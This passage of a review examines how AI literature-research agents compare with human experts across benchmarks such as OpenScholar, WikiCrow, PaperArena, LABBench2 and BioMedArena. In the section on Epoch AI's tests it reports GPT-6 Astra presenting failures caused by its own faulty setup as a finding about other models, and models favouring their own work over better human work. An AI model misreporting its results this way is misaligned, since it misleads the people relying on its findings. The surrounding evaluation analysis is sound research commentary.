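Labelling every article a passing mention, without reading any of them, would have been right 82% of the time but would have missed all 18 important articles, whereas the tools missed none.

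For a reviewer, missing an important article is usually worse than reading an unnecessary one. Claude Code labeled 52 of the 102 articles "in-depth", and a reviewer who read only those would have skipped the other 50 without missing anything important. With Codex, the reviewer would have skipped only 18. But the test included only 18 important articles, so a tool that misses as many as one in six could still have found them all by luck.

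The kappa values are low, but the paper doesn't report how well a second person would have agreed with the published classification. Whether a term is an integral part of an article's argument is partly a matter of opinion. The two doctors in the health study described earlier reached a kappa of 0.52 when they judged whether a review supported a statement. That was a different task, but it suggests that Claude Code's 0.34 should be compared with a value well below 1. Codex and NotebookLM both scored 0.09, which is little better than chance.

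The tools were much better at copying text than at interpreting it. Each had to support its entries with quotations. All 100 of Codex's quotations and all 101 of Claude Code's were word for word, as were 94 of NotebookLM's 101. But their answers varied widely on whether an article described a prefrontal trough, a zone of low pressure ahead of a cold front. According to the review, seven articles did. Codex identified one of the seven and wrongly flagged no others. Claude Code identified four and wrongly flagged 10 others, while NotebookLM identified six and wrongly flagged 33.

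Results elsewhere are just as varied. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered eight questions about weather-modelling papers. Depending on the question, between 86% and 98% of its answers matched answers that people had checked. They also cite a 2025 review of 37 studies that used language models for systematic reviews in health research. Researchers described their own results as promising in 54% of those studies, neutral in 24% and unpromising in 22%.

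## Comparing written syntheses by asking experts to judge them

After finding the papers and extracting the data, a reviewer has to write up their combined findings. Two good write-ups can differ in almost every sentence, so it is difficult to grade them against an answer key. Many researchers ask experts to judge them instead.

In the usual design, a judge sees a question and two answers, one by a person and one by an AI system, in random order and without names. The judge picks the better answer or declares a tie, and may also rate each answer for qualities such as coverage and organisation. Hiding the names helps to stop judges from marking an answer down just because an AI wrote it, but a judge may still guess which answer the AI wrote if it is twice as long and full of phrases in bold type.

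### OpenScholar against experts with an hour per question

The following details of the OpenScholar study come from the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*.

OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers for relevant passages, and a language model drafts an answer from the best ones. The model writes up to three comments on its own draft, searches again if something is missing, revises the answer and checks that its claims have citations. One version uses a small model that the team trained for this task, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Another uses GPT-4o. The study also tested GPT-4o without search.

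The questions came from ScholarQABench, the team's benchmark of 2,967 research questions, but only 108 of these have full answers written by experts. Twelve PhD students and postdocs in computer science, physics and biomedicine wrote the questions and the answers. They had at least three years of research experience and could use ordinary search engines but no AI. On average, they spent 57 minutes on an answer and wrote 290 words citing six papers. The preprint gives their pay as $35 to $40 "per person", which is probably an hourly rate, since nine answers each would have taken more than eight hours.

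The human baseline is therefore what a young researcher can write in an hour about a question they chose themselves. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) uses the term "literature reviews", which usually means something much longer. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers caution that language models can't fully automate this kind of synthesis.

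Sixteen experts judged the answers, including the twelve who had written them, but nobody judged answers to their own questions. One to three judges read each pair, and judges who read the same pair agreed 68% of the time. The last column of the table leaves out ties.

| System | System preferred | Tie | Expert preferred | System's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 37% |
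| OpenScholar, 8B model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 58% |
| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 75% |

Judges preferred the 8B model's answer 51% of the time and the expert's 37% of the time. If each question counts once, the model won about 55 of the 95 comparisons that weren't ties. The 95% interval for its share runs from 48% to 67%, so an even split is still possible. The GPT-4o version's lead is much too large to be due to chance.

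### Did coverage or length decide the votes?

Asai and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to coverage, meaning the breadth and depth of an answer. They read 59 of the judges' written explanations and found that 29% mentioned coverage as a key factor, 23% relevance, 12% organisation and 9% citations.

The ratings for the 8B model are stronger evidence. On a five-point scale, its answers scored 0.7 points higher than the experts' for coverage, but 0.3 lower for organisation and 0.4 lower for relevance. Judges still preferred the model's answers more than half the time, so they seem to have cared more about coverage than about organisation or relevance.

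But longer answers can cover more of a topic. The GPT-4o version averaged 716 words and the 8B version 579, both at least twice as long as the experts' answers. Times Higher Education gives different figures from the *Nature* paper: 1,447 and 706 words for the two versions, compared with 424 for the experts.

To test the effect of length, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise OpenScholar's answers to 50 questions, to an average of 333 words. Judges preferred the summaries to the experts' answers, or called a tie, 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full answers. Extra length therefore can't explain most of the GPT-4o version's success. Some wins may have become ties, though, and we can't tell because the preprint doesn't report the two separately for the summaries. Asai and colleagues didn't run this test on the 8B version, and its smaller lead could be due to length.

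GPT-4o's answers without search averaged 281 words, almost the same as the experts', but judges preferred the experts' answers. When GPT-4o had OpenScholar's search and revision steps, judges preferred its answers to the experts', again at similar lengths. This suggests that content affected the judges' preferences.

The coverage ratings are less reliable than they look. The summaries scored 4.6 for coverage and the full answers 4.4, although a summary can hardly cover more than the text it came from. The difference in samples may explain this, but judges may also have been rating how complete an answer felt.

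The experts' scores also changed with the answer shown beside theirs. The preprint reports how far each system was ahead of or behind the experts, so subtracting that difference from the system's score gives the experts' score in each comparison:

| Expert answers shown beside | Experts' coverage score | Expert answers rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no search | 4.3 | 83.6% |
| OpenScholar, 8B model | 3.6 | 63.4% |
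| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | 3.5 | 57.5% |

The share of the same 108 expert answers that judges rated useful fell by 26 points when the other answer was longer and more detailed. Some of the drop may be due to having different judges. Even so, a result such as "experts found 80% of OpenScholar's answers useful" depends partly on what those experts were comparing the answers with.

### Twelve specialists and six systems

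Some studies ask experts to judge only AI answers. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025; later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) did this for research on cuprates, copper-based materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. A panel of 12 specialists, including some of the field's leading researchers, wrote 67 questions about what decades of experiments have shown.

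Six systems answered the questions in December 2024. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini searched the web. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and a system the team built, drew on 1,726 experimental papers selected from the references of reviews the panel recommended. Nine experts, who didn't know which system had written each answer, graded the text from 0 (bad) to 2 (good) for balance, comprehensiveness, succinctness and supporting evidence. Two experts graded the images, which only Perplexity and the team's system reliably supplied.

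NotebookLM scored significantly higher than every other system for balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. It may have been the least succinct of the six, as Venugopalan and Kim (2026) describe it in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, but the preprint says it did slightly better on succinctness than the web-based systems.

Guo and colleagues conclude that a curated collection of papers leads to better answers, but they base this mostly on NotebookLM's results. Their own system used the same collection, and evidence was the only criterion on which it was significantly better than all four web-based systems. On comprehensiveness, it wasn't significantly better than any of them.

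The instructions may also have helped NotebookLM. The researchers told it to summarise the main competing points of view, and the experts then graded answers for balance. The paper mentions no such instruction for the web-based systems. Many of the researchers work at Google, which makes NotebookLM, and blind grading can't correct for an advantage that comes from the prompt.

All six systems gave satisfactory answers to questions about a well-defined number. They did much worse when the relevant papers didn't use the same words as the question. One question was about the evidence for a quantum critical point, a change of phase at absolute zero that might explain some of the materials' odd behaviour. The panel listed ten kinds of evidence, such as a peak in the specific heat at low temperature, and even the best answers covered only a few. NotebookLM and the team's system missed important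 papers in their own collection because the term "quantum critical point" never appeared in them.

The systems also repeated early claims that later work had overturned, and none could reason from the data in a graph or image. When asked how large the vortices in these materials are, neither of the systems that supplied images found the microscope picture the experts wanted, which has a scale bar for measuring the width.

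The grades are good evidence about which systems did better and what specialists found lacking. But the graders saw no answers by people, so the study has no human baseline to support Guo and colleagues' claim that the systems fall well short of expert performance.

A panel's combined list is also a much higher standard than one specialist's answer. Suppose any one specialist has a 50% chance of thinking of each of the ten kinds of evidence. Twelve specialists together would almost certainly list all ten, but one working alone would list about five. A system that found four would fall far short of the panel but nearly match the individual. Grading a few individual specialists' answers alongside the systems' would have shown how the systems compare with a single specialist.

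### WikiCrow and Wikipedia

An older study compared AI and human writing by checking facts instead of asking judges which they preferred. In 2024, FutureHouse used PaperQA2, the agent it had tested on LitQA2, to build WikiCrow, which writes encyclopedia articles about human genes. WikiCrow produced 240 articles on genes that already had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub. On average, each took about eight minutes and cost $4.48.

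Skarlinski and colleagues took 375 statements from the two sets of articles, shuffled them and asked experts to check them without knowing which set each came from. The table shows the results for the 340 statements they counted as valid.

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |

An unsupported statement can be true but have the wrong citation. Among the unsupported statements, the researchers found 12 reasoning errors for WikiCrow (about 7% of its valid statements) and 26 for Wikipedia (about 15%). These errors included claiming more than the source did.

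WikiCrow's articles were longer than Wikipedia's (1,219 words versus 890), so they had more chances to make mistakes. If both made the same number of statements per word, a typical WikiCrow article would still contain about a quarter fewer unsupported statements than a Wikipedia article. The experts didn't grade whether an article included the most important facts about a gene, so the study doesn't show which was the better summary.

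Wikipedia is also a poor expert baseline. Anyone can edit it, and an unknown mix of people wrote its gene articles at different times for general readers, without a deadline, a fee or an instruction to support every sentence. Yet Skarlinski and colleagues write that PaperQA2 "exceeds the performance of PhD students and postdocs" on both summarising and finding answers. For summarising, the evidence shows only that PaperQA2's statements were better supported than Wikipedia's. That is useful to someone deciding which of the two to read, but a comparison with experts would require biologists to write gene articles under known conditions.

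### Why the preferred answer may be wrong

The WikiCrow graders checked statements against their sources, but OpenScholar's judges had little time to do so. They spent an average of five minutes on each comparison. An expert's answer and one from the GPT-4o version totaled about 1,000 words, which takes four minutes to read at 250 words a minute and leaves one minute to rate both answers and choose between them. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have paid more attention to the quality of the writing than to facts or citations.

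The results for GPT-4o without search show that judges could miss many unsupported citations. An automatic check found that under 1% of GPT-4o's citations supported the sentences they were attached to, compared with 44% for the experts. The check was strict because it ignored support from citations in neighbouring sentences, but it applied the same rule to the experts' citations. Judges still rated 70% of the GPT-4o answers useful and preferred them to the experts' answers 32% of the time.

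OpenScholar's citations were much better, but the GPT-4o version, which judges preferred, scored lower on citations (38%) than the 8B version (42.5%).

An example from the preprint shows how a judge can prefer a misleading answer. The question was whether microcapsules can cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. The expert described an experiment with plastic spheres of three sizes, in which the smallest, about 0.3 micrometres wide, reached the brain within two hours. OpenScholar's answer began with the claim that capsules of 100 to 200 micrometres "can effectively bypass" the barrier. Capsules of that size are more than ten times as wide as a brain capillary, so they could get past the barrier only if someone put them directly into the brain.

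The judge preferred OpenScholar's answer because it listed more capsules that might get through, and gave it 5 out of 5 for both relevance and coverage. One example can't show how often this happens. But in the DeepFact study, even experts who were looking for errors, with their pay at stake, missed more than a quarter of those planted, so experts making a quick comparison probably miss many.

### Ranking systems and judging single qualities

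ScholarQA-CS2, the part of AstaBench that tests written reports, developed from ScholarQABench's computer science questions, as Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) explains. A model judge scores each report on how many of the expected points it covers, how well it stays on topic, how many of its claims have full support from their citations, and how many of its citations support the claims they are attached to.

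*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts' preferences are a good way to check such scores. Five experts, four with PhDs, ranked reports from six systems, three at a time. They spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set, far longer than OpenScholar's judges spent on a pair.

Two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55% of the time. In most of the disagreements, one expert called a tie. When the researchers relaxed the rule for ties, agreement rose to 82.9%, so the experts picked opposite winners in no more than about 17% of pairs.

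Four of the experts then compared reports on 20 questions in or near their own fields. This time they marked each quality separately before giving an overall preference. The table shows how often the model judge's score for a quality agreed with the experts' judgement of that quality and with their overall preference, across 60 pairs of reports.

| Quality scored by the model judge | Agreement with experts' overall preference | Agreement with experts' marks for that quality |
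|---|---|---|
| Covers the expected points | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Stays on topic | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Claims have support from citations | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Citations support their claims | 53.3% | 50.0% |

Experts' preferences between reports barely predicted which report covered more of the expected points, so the researchers had to ask about coverage directly. Factual accuracy also has to be asked about directly, but researchers have studied it much less often than overall quality. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) compiled 3,478 human comparisons of overall quality but only 469 of factuality.

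Two experts can give the same scores for each quality and still prefer different reports, because they weight the qualities differently. Suppose one report scores 5 for coverage and 2 for citations, while another scores 3 and 5. An expert who weights both equally will prefer the second report, by 4 to 3.5. One who gives coverage three times the weight of citations will prefer the first, by 4.25 to 3.5. In the study, one expert's preferences mostly followed their own scores for coverage and relevance, while another put much more weight on whether claims had support.

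Preferences work better for ranking whole systems, because individual differences partly cancel out over many questions. If judges have a 60% chance of preferring the better system's answer, a single vote is weak evidence, but that system will win a majority of 200 independent votes more than 99% of the time. Hwang and colleagues compared the experts' rankings with the model judge's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.40 for the six systems and 0.25 for individual reports. The figure for systems rose to 0.70 without Elicit, a commercial research tool whose reports the team had reformatted.

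Averaging doesn't remove a bias that most judges share. If experts tend to favour the answer that looks more complete, more votes only make that result look more certain. OpenScholar's 70% is therefore good evidence that researchers would choose its answers over those an expert wrote in an hour, but much weaker evidence that they were more accurate.

### What an answer key misses

A synthesis is arguably meant above all to be useful, and marking it against a key may not measure that. An answer can contain every point in the key and still be badly organised, too technical or overloaded with background. Asai and colleagues found that the experts who wrote their key often asked for background that the question didn't strictly need, which gave language models an advantage because they are good at supplying it.

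Judges can also take the reader into account. One question asked for the latest work on using a certain type of language model to search for passages. The judge noticed that the expert's answer covered more recent papers, but slightly preferred OpenScholar's broader answer because the question seemed to come from a novice. Another judge might reasonably have preferred the expert's answer, since the question asked for the latest work. Scoring the answers against a key couldn't have shown that the choice depended on the reader.

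In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), most of the experts who tried a system for answering questions about papers preferred being told that it lacked the information over getting an unreliable answer. Scoring by accuracy alone gives both responses zero.

This is a good reason to ask experts what they prefer, but they can judge usefulness only from what they notice. They can see how well organised and detailed a synthesis is by reading it, but they will notice a missing paper only if they already know it exists, and a misreported result only if they know the source or open it. Researchers who are new to the topic need a synthesis most and are the least likely to notice either problem.

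## Why agents fall short, and how much is due to tools and access

When an agent misses a paper or misreports a result, the cause is often a small mistake several steps earlier, such as searching for the wrong term or taking a number from the wrong row of a table. Some studies record every step an agent takes, and others change its tools while keeping the questions the same. Together they give a rough idea of where the mistakes come from.

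### How small mistakes add up

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a six-step question 53% of the time, but an eight-step question only 43% of the time.

Small differences in reliability at each step can become large differences in accuracy on whole questions. On six-step questions, a person who is right 97% of the time at each step gets about 83% of the questions right, while an agent that is right 85.4% of the time gets about 39%. Those totals are close to PaperArena's 83.5% and 38.8%, so a difference of about 12 points per step would be enough to produce its 45-point gap. This is only an illustration, because PaperArena's questions vary in length and nobody measured the success rate per step.

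The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs them, and neither assumption quite holds. Errors that cluster in the same questions spoil fewer answers than errors spread evenly. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of the questions, because the papers are clearly laid out, and is right 80% of the time per step on the other half. Its average is still 90% per step, but it gets all the steps right on 58% of eight-step questions instead of 43%.

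Fixing mistakes makes an even bigger difference. An agent that fixes half of its mistakes effectively gets 95% of steps right and completes 66% of eight-step questions. If it fixes four in five, it completes 85%.

When a tool fails, PaperArena's harness sends the agent the error message, and the agent can try again until it runs out of steps. But many mistakes don't produce an error message. If the agent copies 65.4 from the wrong row of a table, the code that subtracts it from another number will still run without an error.

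The simple calculation can also be too optimistic. Later steps may be harder than earlier ones, because the agent has more text to keep track of. *BioMedArena* notes that an agent doing biomedical research can accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool output and reasoning before it answers, which may be more than the model can take in at once.

### Where PaperArena's agents went wrong

The people who prepared PaperArena's questions also recorded the shortest tool chain that would answer each one. Wang and colleagues compared these chains with Gemini 2.5 Pro's tool use in the single-agent harness. The model ran code more than five times as often as necessary and searched the web more than twice as often as necessary, but parsed PDFs about as often as needed.

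Wang and colleagues interpret the extra code use as brute-force trial and error, but some of it may have been debugging. An agent that runs a script, gets an error, fixes the script and runs it again uses the code tool twice, while the shortest chain uses it once.

They also measured efficiency, the share of an agent's tool calls that belong to the shortest chain. Gemini averaged 9.8 calls per question with an efficiency of 41%, or roughly four useful calls and six others. The three PhD candidates averaged 6.5 steps with an efficiency of 75%, or about five useful steps and fewer than two others. Gemini therefore took more steps than the candidates but fewer useful ones. The comparison is loose because a person can read a table without calling a tool, and the paper doesn't explain how people's steps were counted.

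Extra steps don't necessarily lead to wrong answers. In the same harness, Qwen3-235B-Instruct was more efficient than Qwen3-235B-Thinking (37% versus 31%) but less accurate (23% versus 30%). The efficiency measure also counts a sensible second check as waste, along with any route to the right answer that the question writers didn't anticipate.

To find out what went wrong in the agents' runs, Wang and colleagues looked at the error messages and at what the agents did next. They sorted the failures into four types:

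- In a parameter error, the agent gives a tool faulty input. One agent ran code containing a variable that it hadn't defined.
- In a logical error, it does things in an impossible order. One agent tried to analyse a figure in a PDF that it hadn't parsed yet.
- In a redundant action, it checks something it already knows. One agent searched a paper's text to confirm an improvement it had already worked out, and found only the rounded figure of "approximately 7%".
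- In a tool execution error, the tool itself fails, for example because a database takes too long to respond.

Tool execution errors made up less than 15% of failures, averaged over five models in the single-agent harness. Open-weight models made more parameter and logical errors, while the closed models that reason at length before acting tended to run redundant checks.

This figure shows only that the tools rarely crashed, so better tools could still help considerably. A tool can run without an error and still not return what the agent needs. A web search may return ten irrelevant pages, or a citation tool may return only a paper's title, abstract and link when the agent needs a number from its results table.

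A tool can limit an agent even when it works, as with the Qwen models. These models can't process images, so the figure tool had GPT-4o add a description of each figure to its caption. If the description left out the value needed to answer a question, the model couldn't recover it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 12.5% on questions about figures and tables, compared with 31.2% on questions that combined several papers. The difference is large, but its exact size is uncertain because PaperArena's scores by ability don't add up to this model's overall score.

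### Giving the agent the plan

An agent can fail because it chose the wrong steps or because it carried out the right steps badly. To separate these causes, Wang and colleagues gave a single agent the shortest tool chain before it started. This agent did better than both single agents and multi-agent teams that had to plan for themselves.

Suppose an agent answers 36 of 100 questions with its own plan and 50 with the plan provided. Its planning cost it 14 questions. It lost the other 50 for different reasons, such as typing a bad search query, misreading a table or running into a mistake in the answer key. (These numbers are made up to show the method.)

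Agents with the correct chain still wasted more tool calls as the questions got longer, sometimes because they gave the right tool the wrong input. Better planning alone would therefore not have closed the gap.

The experiment probably overstates how much poor planning hurts agents' performance, because the tool chain also hints at where to find the answer. An agent told to look up a citation, parse a second PDF, read a table and run code knows that the answer depends on a table in a cited paper. The PhD candidates had to work that out for themselves.

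The multi-agent harness is another way to separate planning from execution. Most of the raw tool output stays out of the manager agent's context because the other agents handle it in their own. Efficiency rose for eight of the nine models, with o4-mini-high improving most, from 35% to 43%. Keeping search results and error messages out of the manager's context seems to help it plan, although the teams also differed from the single agents in other ways.

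### Finding a figure and reading it

LABBench2, the harder successor to LAB-Bench, separates finding information from understanding it. Laurent and colleagues wrote 101 questions about figures and 100 about tables in biology papers, and asked each in three ways. In the first version, the model receives an image of the figure or table. In the second, it receives the whole paper as a PDF and has to find the right part. In the third, it receives only the question and has to find the paper as well.

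Scores fell with each added step. The models could read most of what they were given, especially tables, but did much worse when they had to find the paper first. Since the question and the correct answer stayed the same, the drop must have come from the extra searching. A low score on questions about figures is therefore weak evidence that a model can't read figures.

Questions about DNA sequences show the same pattern. Models did about as well with the sequence in a file as with it in the prompt, but did very badly when they had to retrieve it from a database. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores with files were artificially low because OpenAI's interface didn't support the right file types.

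Laurent and colleagues also ran each model with and without web search and code execution. The tools helped a lot on questions about research papers, patents and clinical trials. They also helped with supplementary files, the extra data and methods published alongside a paper, but scores there stayed well below those for the main text. Laurent and colleagues suspect this is because supplementary files come in a mixture of PDFs, spreadsheets and other formats. Specialised databases remained among the hardest sources even with tools, because an agent has to work with each database's own identifiers and pick the right record from several with similar names.

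The drop of 26 to 46 points from LAB-Bench to LABBench2 is much harder to interpret, because several things changed at once. The questions were mostly new and no longer multiple choice, and many tasks required the model to find its own source.

Losing the options probably explains part of the drop. With five options, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score 60% on average, and guessing adds at most 20 points on average. Even the smallest drop, 26 points, is larger than that.

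But options can also help an agent catch mistakes. If a model calculates 4.1 when the choices are 1.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.0, it can detect the error and try again. Without options, a misread table may go unnoticed, so an open question about the same table could lower an agent's score a lot, even if its ability to search and read hasn't changed.

### What tools and a better harness can add

*BioMedArena* is a toolkit for testing biomedical agents with different models, tools and harnesses. Its developers, mostly at the University of Oxford, ran 821 LABBench2 questions in two setups. In one, the model had no tools and thought at length before answering. In the other, it had tools and a new harness called Mutual-Evolve.

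On questions about the text of papers, patents and trials, where six models already averaged 75% to 93% without tools, the second setup added at most 9.4 points. The gains were much larger on material that a model without tools can't open:

| Where the answer is | Gain with tools and the new harness |
|---|---|
| Supplementary files | 38.1 points |
| Databases | 41.9 points |
| Tables | 52.0 points |
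| Figures | 12.9 points |

Scores on the first three rose from between 10% and 25% to between 50% and 65%. Scores on figures rose to only about 26%, but the toolkit handled mostly text, so this low score is weak evidence of how well the models can interpret images. In a separate set of chemistry questions that came with their images, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 19.2% to 62.6% with the same harness.

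The high scores without tools conflict with Laurent and colleagues' finding that search helped a lot on the same three kinds of text question. Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5, so newer models can't fully explain the difference. In the European laboratory's test, GPT-5.4 answered only 17.6% of open-ended LitQA2 questions without search. More lenient marking might be one reason for the high scores, since BioMedArena uses a model judge to reconsider answers that fail an exact match. Because the results conflict, the small gains on text questions aren't good evidence that models no longer need to search.

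The 38 to 52 points also combine the effects of the tools and the harness. In a smaller experiment that separates them better, the researchers ran one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in several harnesses on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. These aren't literature tasks, but the results show how much a harness can change a score.

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No tools | 20.8% |
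| One round of tool use | 27.5% |
| ReAct-style loop | 32.2% |
| Several separate runs and a majority vote | 35.6% |
| Mutual-Evolve, light version | 41.6% |
| Mutual-Evolve, heavy version | 44.9% |

The light version of Mutual-Evolve got 62 questions right, compared with 41 for a single round of tool use. It works like this:

1. Four copies of the model work on the question separately for ten rounds, each with a different amount of randomness in its output.
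2. They then start to share notes on failed approaches, useful strategies, tool results and facts, and read each other's notes every third round.
3. Each copy reviews all the notes and gives a final answer.
4. The copies vote. Each has one vote plus a tenth of a vote for every note it contributed.

When the copies could share notes from the start, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 32.9%, about the same as the ReAct-style loop. An early wrong guess can spread to all four copies, and then the vote can't correct it. Removing the extra voting weight lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, or one question.

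More elaborate harnesses weren't always better. Eight copies and a version that cleared old tool results from the model's context each scored 36.9%, lower than four copies. With only 149 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

### What this means for a gap measured in one harness

If a group of experts had scored 50% on those 149 questions, they would be 22.5 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one round of tool use, but only about 5 points ahead of the same model in the heavy version of Mutual-Evolve. Reporting only one of these figures as the gap between experts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be accurate but misleading.

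A harness helps some models much more than others, so it can't be treated as adding a fixed amount to every model's score. The table shows results for five models on the LABBench2 questions.

| Model | No tools | Tools and Mutual-Evolve | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.2% | 82.3% | 31.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.3% | 74.3% | 25.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.5% | 72.1% | 23.6 points |
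| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.1% | 70.9% | 18.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.9% | 59.8% | 7.9 points |

Without tools, the five models scored within 4 points of each other, and Gemini 3 Flash was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. With tools and the new harness, Opus led Gemini 3 Flash by more than 22 points. The order can also change with the task. On BixBench, the bioinformatics benchmark, the same harness raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 43.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 7.8, but lowered an Nvidia model's by 2.5.

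PaperArena tested its agents in two fairly standard harnesses, with the same settings for every model. Its scores are therefore a lower bound on what those models could have done, and a harness designed around one of them might have narrowed the gap with human experts a lot.

A specially designed harness can produce inflated scores, though. BioMedArena chose how its harness manages long contexts partly by its results on the Humanity's Last Exam and BixBench questions, and then reported its scores on both. The gain from the harness might be smaller on new questions.

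The amount of computation also matters. Mutual-Evolve runs four copies of a model, each of which must use tools in at least ten rounds before it can answer. Because the copies share findings and vote, they are more like a team of four experts than a single expert.

### Judgement

A competent person could verify the answers to many of the tasks above in a few minutes. Far fewer tests measure the judgement needed to decide which studies to trust, which finding matters most or whether a surprising result is real.

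For one new part of LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues took 100 published systematic reviews and found studies that the reviewers had considered but excluded. Each of the 150 questions names one of these studies and the review's research question, and asks why the reviewers excluded the study. The model gets no checklist of common flaws, so it has to work out what is wrong with the study. But the answer key gives the reason the reviewers recorded, and a weak study may have several flaws that would each justify excluding it.

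Epoch AI's tests of AI on its own staff's work cover judgement more broadly. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in October 2026, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A score of 100% on Epoch's rubric means that it could safely hand the task over to AI.

The two leading models, which averaged 65%, did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required inferring a pattern from examples or deciding what was important. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other AI models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them.

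This kind of mistake doesn't trigger an error message. Every step ran, and the failure rate was a real number. A careful researcher would have been suspicious that so many runs came back empty, and would have checked the settings before writing anything up. An agent summarising a paper could make the same mistake by reporting a flaw in the experiment as a finding.

Hong graded the work in the November test by hand. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though they score about the same on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. A model's benchmark scores can therefore be a poor guide to how well it does this sort of work.

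On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered most. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. In literature studies that use a model as the judge, this preference could raise the agents' scores and lower the experts'.

Epoch's standard for passing is demanding. If a task has ten rubric items and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. The chance of success falls in the same way over long tool chains. A supervisor could fix one or two weak points, so work that fails the standard may still save time.

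Epoch's results show how far the models fell short of what its staff want from finished work. They don't provide a human baseline, because they don't show how often employees' own first drafts meet every item. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 had learned to do it acceptably most of the time. Like adversarial filtering, dropping tasks that models can do lowers their average score. Adding one task with a score of 100% to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to 68%.

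### Do models lack records of how experts search?

Agents may show poor judgement partly because language models learn mostly from finished texts. A published paper includes conclusions and references, but rarely the search terms that led nowhere, the papers its author gave up on after reading the methods, or a colleague's suggestion to look in another field. If models were trained on few records of this process, they may imitate finished papers without having learned how experts find and assess sources.

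Experienced researchers learn the different words people in their field use for the same thing, often without ever writing them down. AI systems may lack this knowledge. That would fit the physics study, where the systems kept close to the keywords they were given, and the superconductor study, where two systems missed papers that didn't use the question's wording.

Some of these records exist, however. Systematic reviews usually publish their search terms, and many list the studies they excluded and why. This made it possible for Laurent and colleagues to write their 150 questions. The lists leave out most of the dead ends, but they show why experts rejected particular studies, and models have probably seen many of these lists in training.

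Agents can also learn to search without copying anyone. A developer can give a model thousands of questions with known answers, let it try different searches and reward the ones that succeed. This works best when answers are easy to check, so it should improve fact-finding faster than judgement about which papers matter. The results so far are consistent with that, but they could equally be explained by judgement being harder.

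In PaperArena's experiment, agents did better when they were given a tool chain, which is a short record of how an expert would approach the question. But they received it while answering, so the experiment can't show that agents fall short because their training lacked such records. Testing that would require training two copies of a model, one with records of experts' searches and one with the same amount of other text, and comparing them on new questions. None of the studies discussed here did this.

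### How much each cause explains

The gap between agents and experts can't be divided into fixed shares, such as 20 points for access and 10 for planning, because the causes' effects multiply and each share depends on the order in which someone fixes the causes. Suppose an agent can open the right paper for 60% of questions, makes a good plan for 80% and reads the evidence correctly for 80%, and needs all three to answer. If the three are independent, it will get 38% of questions right.

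Fixing access alone would raise the agent's score from 38% to 64%, a gain of 26 points. If planning and reading were already fixed, the agent would score 60%, and fixing access would add 40 points. Both gains are correct measures of how much access matters. A study that changes only one factor measures that factor's effect for the agent and conditions tested, and the effect could be larger or smaller for a better agent.

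Of the possible causes, access has been tested most directly. In the Spanish plume study, a library login alone nearly doubled the number of articles that Codex found. But that was one search on one topic. Access probably explains much less of the gap between agents and experts in PaperArena, because the papers its questions started from were all free to read.

The evidence about tools is less clear. Laurent and colleagues switched web search and code execution on and off together, so the effects of the two tools are hard to separate. BioMedArena's main comparison changed the tools, the harness and the amount of thinking at once. Its experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 held the model fixed, and the comparison with and without early note-sharing changed only one feature of the harness.

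LABBench2 provides a clean test of how models handle figures because it asks each question in three versions. Newer models are clearly better at reading figures, and finding the right figure is now the larger problem. Two of the five models in PaperArena's breakdown couldn't process images, while the models in LABBench2, most of them less than a year newer, could read many of the figures they were given.

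PaperArena tested planning fairly directly, although the plan it supplied was also a hint. Newer models have helped, but unevenly. In AstaBench, switching from o3 to GPT-5 improved results on one biology search task far more than on most other benchmarks.

None of these studies tested judgement on its own. A direct test would give experts and agents the same papers, already open and in a readable format, and ask which findings to trust. Searching, access and file formats could not then explain any difference in their answers.

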